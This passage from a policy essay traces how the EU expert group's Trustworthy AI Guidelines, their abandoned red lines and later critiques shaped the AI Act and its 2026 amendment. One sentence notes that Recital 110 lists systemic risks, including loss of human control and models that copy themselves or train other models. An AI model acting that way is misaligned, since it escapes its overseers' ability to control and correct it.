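- stronger limits on biometrics and specific criteria for red lines, according to Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*.

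Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group also spoke out against lethal weapons. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes a warning that a pervasive surveillance system to "secure society" would be "extremely dangerous" if governments took it to extremes.

Within three months, all the subjects of the abandoned red lines were back in some form as advice to governments, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ethics phase kept prohibitions off the agenda. A sceptic could reply that recommending a ban commits a company to much less than accepting one in a code it may have to follow. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* reports that Hidvegi also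 found the recommendations too vague about safeguards, red lines and enforcement. Her organisation thought their overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as possible.

By 2020, Metzinger's complaint had changed. In February, the Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed mandatory checks on some systems before they went on sale. He and Coeckelbergh, writing in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, called those checks the strongest proposal in the document. But they objected to confining the checks to high-risk sectors, because harmful applications can appear in any sector, and they found no commitment on autonomous weapons. They wrote that ethics had vanished from the text and that the Commission had not even waited for the group's final results. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

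This is stronger evidence that the Guidelines were decoration than that they delayed binding rules. The Commission was moving towards such rules less than a year after the Guidelines appeared, but it gave little attention to the ethicists in the process.

### Is the fault in ethics itself?

Some critics went further and gave up on ethics as a tool for governing technology, preferring human rights law or the social study of technology. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in 2020 that companies' misuse of ethics is no reason to abandon ethical reasoning. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, partly accepts her defence. He agrees that misusing ethics is different from practising it, but asks why ethics is so easy to misuse.

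He answers that the field produces lists of principles, which are easy to adopt and ignore. He mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines made no difference to software engineers' behaviour. As an alternative, he points to a 1970s US commission on medical research, whose members usually agreed on what to do in particular cases and disagreed only when they discussed the principles behind their decisions.

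The expert group's members agreed on principles but disagreed about cases such as scoring and long-term risks, the reverse of what happened in the medical example. This supports van Maanen's suspicion that agreement on principles is easy to reach. It also makes his remedy of discussing cases look harder than that example suggests, because discussion is unlikely to bring agreement when some members work for firms with money at stake in the outcome.

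Wagner's conclusion was milder than his paper's title. He set out six minimum criteria for serious ethics, and the Guidelines meet some of them. The group consulted outsiders, derived its values from a stated source and did not offer those values as a substitute for fundamental rights. But there is no independent oversight, and the public had to learn from interviews why the red lines disappeared. Wagner also wanted a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law. The Guidelines largely do not address this because they presume that everyone obeys the law.

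### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the term "trustworthy AI" itself, an objection that didn't depend on companies being in the group. He called the term conceptual nonsense because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would help an unethical corporation behave unethically more effectively.

The Guidelines address this by applying trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself, throughout its life cycle. On that definition, the unethical corporation does not have Trustworthy AI, however well its software works. Metzinger's example therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it does show how easily the label can mislead, since a buyer who sees "trustworthy" on a product will reasonably take it to describe the product. For example, if a careful firm builds a face-recognition system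 and sells it to a police force that uses it to follow journalists, the AI is no longer trustworthy in the Guidelines' sense, even though the software and the firm's records are the same as before the sale.

More recently, Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, tries to explain how the word could apply to an AI system alone. The paper starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, in which we trust people when we think they have committed themselves to something and we count on them to follow through. On Ferrario's account, an AI system is worthy of trust if it upholds commitments tied to its intended function, such as staying accurate, limiting bias and remaining open to audit. These commitments are documented, so an auditor can check whether the system still meets them. Ferrario applies this to the AI Act, under which a substantially modified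 system can need a new assessment.

This gives "trustworthy" a testable meaning, but it is closer to Metzinger's view than it first appears. One of Ferrario's cases is a program that sorts emergency patients by priority. The program can't promise anything, so the commitments recorded in the documents are those of the company that sells it. The hospital's own engineers also modify the program without the company's oversight, which makes it unclear who is still committed to what. Calling the system "trustworthy" works as shorthand only while somebody is still bound by commitments about it. Commitments in Hawley's sense also need not be moral, so a system could meet every commitment made about it and still serve a bad purpose.

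Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, suggest that the vagueness was useful. They call "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning stays open so that people with different aims can unite behind it. Lawyers could support lawful AI, ethicists could support ethical AI, and industry could support robust AI. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry's interests still prevailed, which leaves ethicists to choose between endorsing industry and openly opposing it.

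The group was less neatly divided than their three camps suggest, as they partly admit. A Zalando employee helped draft the red lines, and two academics fought the passage on long-term risks. But the theory does explain why the phrase lasted despite its obvious flaw, even among people who had pointed it out. In their 2020 article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh repeated the conceptual objection but still called the Commission's emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said that the basic European idea was exactly right and suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with climate protection.

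## How much of the seven became law in the EU AI Act

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised the mandatory checks proposed in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, and these checks became the core of the AI Act. The Commission noted that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. It proposed binding rules on these subjects and on training data, accuracy and robustness, but not on environmental well-being. The rules would apply only to high-risk systems.

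The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act kept roughly the same selection. In an explanatory memorandum, the Commission said the requirements for high-risk systems were derived from the Guidelines.

### Parliament's attempt to cover every AI system

In September 2022, a committee of the European Parliament tried to extend the requirements beyond high-risk systems. *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (European Parliament, 2022) proposed a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", under which everyone who supplied or used AI professionally "shall respect" six principles from the Guidelines. The full Parliament softened this in its amendments of 14 June 2023 (published in the EU's Official Journal as European Parliament, 2024), under which operators "shall make their best efforts" to follow the principles.

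Even that was weaker than it sounded. For high-risk systems, companies would have satisfied the principles by meeting the Act's specific requirements. For other systems, they could have used existing provisions, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". An authority would have struggled to penalise a company that ignored the principles altogether.

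A later paragraph of Article 4a had more force. It required the Commission to include the principles in its requests for technical standards, and required the standards organisations to treat them as objectives when writing standards for high-risk systems.

Article 4a was dropped in the negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. Its definitions moved to Recital 27, in the preamble. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself. The change made little difference to companies, since Article 4a would have added hardly any obligations for them, but it relieved the standards organisations of more, because Recital 27 only encourages them to take the principles into account.

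### Seven names and six definitions

Recital 27 describes the seven as "non-binding ethical principles". The expert group had called them requirements and used "principles" for the four ideas behind them. The new term describes their legal status more accurately, and it leaves the word "requirements" for the Act's binding rules.

The recital names all seven requirements and defines all of them except accountability. The omission comes from Parliament's list in Article 4a, which defined the other six in almost the same words and left accountability out. The recital also uses two names for one requirement. It first lists "societal and environmental well-being", as the Guidelines do, and then defines "social and environmental well-being", as Article 4a did. The drafters evidently combined the expert group's list of names with Parliament's definitions.

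Parliament's reason for omitting accountability is less clear. The Legal Affairs Committee referred to the expert group's "seven key requirements" and listed seven items, but one of them, the protection of fundamental rights, is not among the group's seven. Neither text gives a reason, though the members may have thought that a law with fines makes companies accountable anyway.

Recital 27 attributes its definitions to the Guidelines, but this is misleading for fairness. The recital defines fairness as avoiding discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law". The expert group set no such limit. It treated obeying the law as a separate condition and asked for fairness as well, so the Guidelines also cover biases that are unfair but legal.

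Recital 7 also refers to the Guidelines, which it says the rules for high-risk systems should "take into account". Parliament had wanted those rules to be "consistent with" the Guidelines.

Article 95 gives the Guidelines their only real role in the Act's operative part. According to the text in *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate codes of conduct, but companies don't have to sign them. The codes can include elements of the Guidelines, environmental sustainability and stakeholder participation. Under Recital 165, they should also have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, which ALTAI lacks.

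### Which requirements bind whom

The binding rules are in the articles of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Most of them apply to "providers", the Act's term for anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. In the table, "binding" means the Act imposes a duty, even if that duty does not apply yet.

| Requirement | Main articles | Whom they bind | Status |
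|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design that allows oversight); 26 (competent overseers); 27 (assessment of effects on fundamental rights) | Providers (14); deployers (26); public bodies and some private deployers (27) | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Providers | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of data) | Providers | Binding for high-risk systems; privacy itself falls mainly under data protection law |
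| Transparency | 12 (logs); 13 (instructions); 50 (disclosure of AI); 86 (explanation of decisions) | Providers (12, 13, 50); deployers (50, 86) | Binding; Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias); 16 (accessibility); 95 (participation, diverse teams) | Providers (10, 16); nobody (95) | Partial |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (codes of conduct) | Nobody | Mostly voluntary |
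| Accountability | 17 (quality management); 26 (monitoring, keeping logs); 27; 86 | Providers (17); deployers (26, 27, 86) | Partial: duties to document and explain, but no new right to compensation |

Hiring tools count as high-risk, so the invented company that screens job applications will have to do several things that were only questions in ALTAI. It must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their fundamental rights can also ask what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, which goes further than ALTAI did.

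The Act still leaves gaps. An ordinary private employer need not carry out the assessment in Article 27, which applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. No article determines whether the company may shortlist 30% of the men and 18% of the women. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach, but people who want compensation have to rely on other laws, such as those on defective products.

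### Why the environment and participation stayed voluntary

The Commission's 2021 proposal already left environmental sustainability and stakeholder participation to voluntary codes. This is probably partly because the Act follows EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets a specification. A laboratory can measure a system's error rate, but no comparable test shows whether the maker consulted enough people. A system's energy use also depends on the data centre it runs in and how many people use it.

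The Act's treatment of accessibility for people with disabilities supports this explanation. Accessibility belongs to the same requirement as participation, yet Article 16 makes it binding for high-risk systems. The drafters could simply refer to two older EU directives that already set accessibility requirements.

Politics mattered too, because the European Parliament proposed binding versions of some requirements in 2023 and they were left out of the final Act. Parliament's amendments would have required deployers assessing a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights to notify, as far as possible, representatives of the people likely to be affected. Parliament exempted small and medium-sized firms because it thought they might find such consultation difficult. The final Act makes consultation optional for everyone. Parliament also wanted environmental standards for foundation models,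 the large models on which other systems are built.

Little of the environmental requirement became law. Providers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission must request standards for reducing the resources that high-risk systems use. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of companies' own obligations "meager". That seems fair, since a company can meet the documentation requirement without limiting its energy consumption.

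### The abandoned red lines and Article 5

Article 5 lists uses of AI that the EU prohibits, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Of the four red lines that the expert group dropped, citizen scoring came closest to a ban. The Commission's proposal covered only scoring by public authorities. Parliament removed that limit, and the final ban includes companies, as the Guidelines' concern about scoring did. But the ban applies only when a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. This is closer to the weaker rule in the final Guidelines, which allowed scoring with a clear justification, than to Metzinger and Bergmann's red line. However, a regulator or a court now decides what counts as justified, instead of the officials who want the scores.

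The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to carry out certain searches for victims and missing people, prevent grave threats, or find suspects of serious crimes. In 2023 Parliament voted to delete the exceptions and extend the ban to all users, but negotiators restored the exceptions and limited the ban to law enforcement again. Article 5 also prohibits building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

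Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. For most companies this is close to a ban on covert AI, although covert AI is not on the Act's list of prohibitions. Systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime are exempt from the requirement.

The red line on autonomous weapons did not become law, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2022, the Legal Affairs Committee wanted to delete the Commission's narrower military exclusion. The deletion would have brought military systems under the Act's general rules but would not have prohibited research on weapons.

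The Act also prohibits some practices that the expert group had left to case-by-case judgment. The Guidelines used predictive policing as an example of a conflict between ethical principles. Article 5 now bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban forecasting where burglaries will occur.

The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. The 2026 amendment added the ninth by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers both tools made for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

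### What the Act adds to the Guidelines

The expert group set the same seven requirements for every system and left each organisation to judge how strictly to apply them. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal. This addresses one of the main faults of ALTAI, which does not weight by risk. Most product recommenders face few or no duties under the Act, while systems that assess an offender's risk are either high-risk or prohibited. The drawback is that a system just outside the high-risk categories escapes nearly all of the Act's duties, however badly it affects people.

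The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Council and Parliament added these rules, which were in neither the Guidelines nor the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Recital 110 lists possible risks, including problems with human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. This brings back some of what the expert group cut from its section on long-term risks, which in draft had raised concerns about systems that build ever more powerful successors.

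### How much influence did the Guidelines have?

The Act's citations of the Guidelines are weak evidence of influence, because they are mostly in recitals and politicians can cite a text out of courtesy. The shared wording in Recital 27 is not much stronger evidence, because Parliament wrote those definitions and they are not legally binding.

The Commission's 2021 memorandum is stronger evidence because it concerns the binding rules and names the Guidelines as their source. The articles fit this account, since the requirements for high-risk systems also cover data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The White Paper had identified human oversight as a gap in existing law.

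But much of the Act has other origins. Recital 9 ties it to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system of product rules from 2008. That system supplied the assessment before sale, the role of harmonised standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Recital 10 builds on data protection law, which already gave people rights concerning fully automated decisions and required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data. Requirements for accuracy and record-keeping would probably have appeared in any product-safety law for software. Recital 8 also refers to Parliament's October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI.

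The parts of the seven requirements that had little basis in these older laws are a fair test of the Guidelines' influence. Of these, human oversight became binding, while participation and environmental well-being did not. The Guidelines seem to have influenced which subjects the Act covers, but a subject became a duty only if it fitted the framework of product safety law.

### Value choices in technical standards

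The binding articles are often as vague as the Guidelines. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the Act does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Under the Act, authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers the requirement and appears in the Official Journal. Suppose providers following a standard had to test hiring tools by comparing how often the tools shortlist equally qualified men and women. The invented tool, with selection rates of 30% and 18%, would pass that test but fail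 under a standard that required equal selection rates. The choice between these ideas of fairness is moral and political, yet technical committees would make it, and companies have the money and staff to send people to those committees.

The European Parliament saw the problem and, besides proposing the paragraph in Article 4a, asked in 2023 for balanced representation of interests in standards work. It also wanted standards for AI in the workplace to cover only technical specifications and procedures.

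Companies do not have to use the standards, and a company that follows one can still lose a discrimination case because older equality laws continue to apply. The Commission can also refuse to publish an inadequate standard in the Official Journal. But a company without a legal department will in practice treat the standard as the law.

Most of the standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so the hardest questions about fairness and accuracy are still open.

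### What applies in December 2026

The missing standards helped to delay the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives their lateness as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June, as the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records, and it entered into force on 27 July. (Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which is a mistake.)

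The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the first eight prohibitions took effect;
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models took effect;
- 2 August 2026: most other rules took effect, including the transparency duties in Article 50, and enforcement began for the rules in force;
- 2 December 2026: the ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material took effect, and older generative systems had to start marking their output as artificial;
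- 2 December 2027: the duties will begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing;
- 2 August 2028: they will begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the amendment did not suspend any duties that already applied. But most of the table above describes rules that do not apply yet. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in that chapter. So a rejected applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

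The amendment also changed some of the Act's substance. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to support their staff's learning, with no guaranteed level. A new Article 4a, unrelated to Parliament's 2023 article, lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would work, and they must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This settles one form of the conflict between fairness and privacy that the Guidelines had left to each organisation, though outside high-risk systems the article permits such checks without requiring them.

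Systems already on the market before the deadline are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that first lawfully sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final date for compliance, 2 August 2030.
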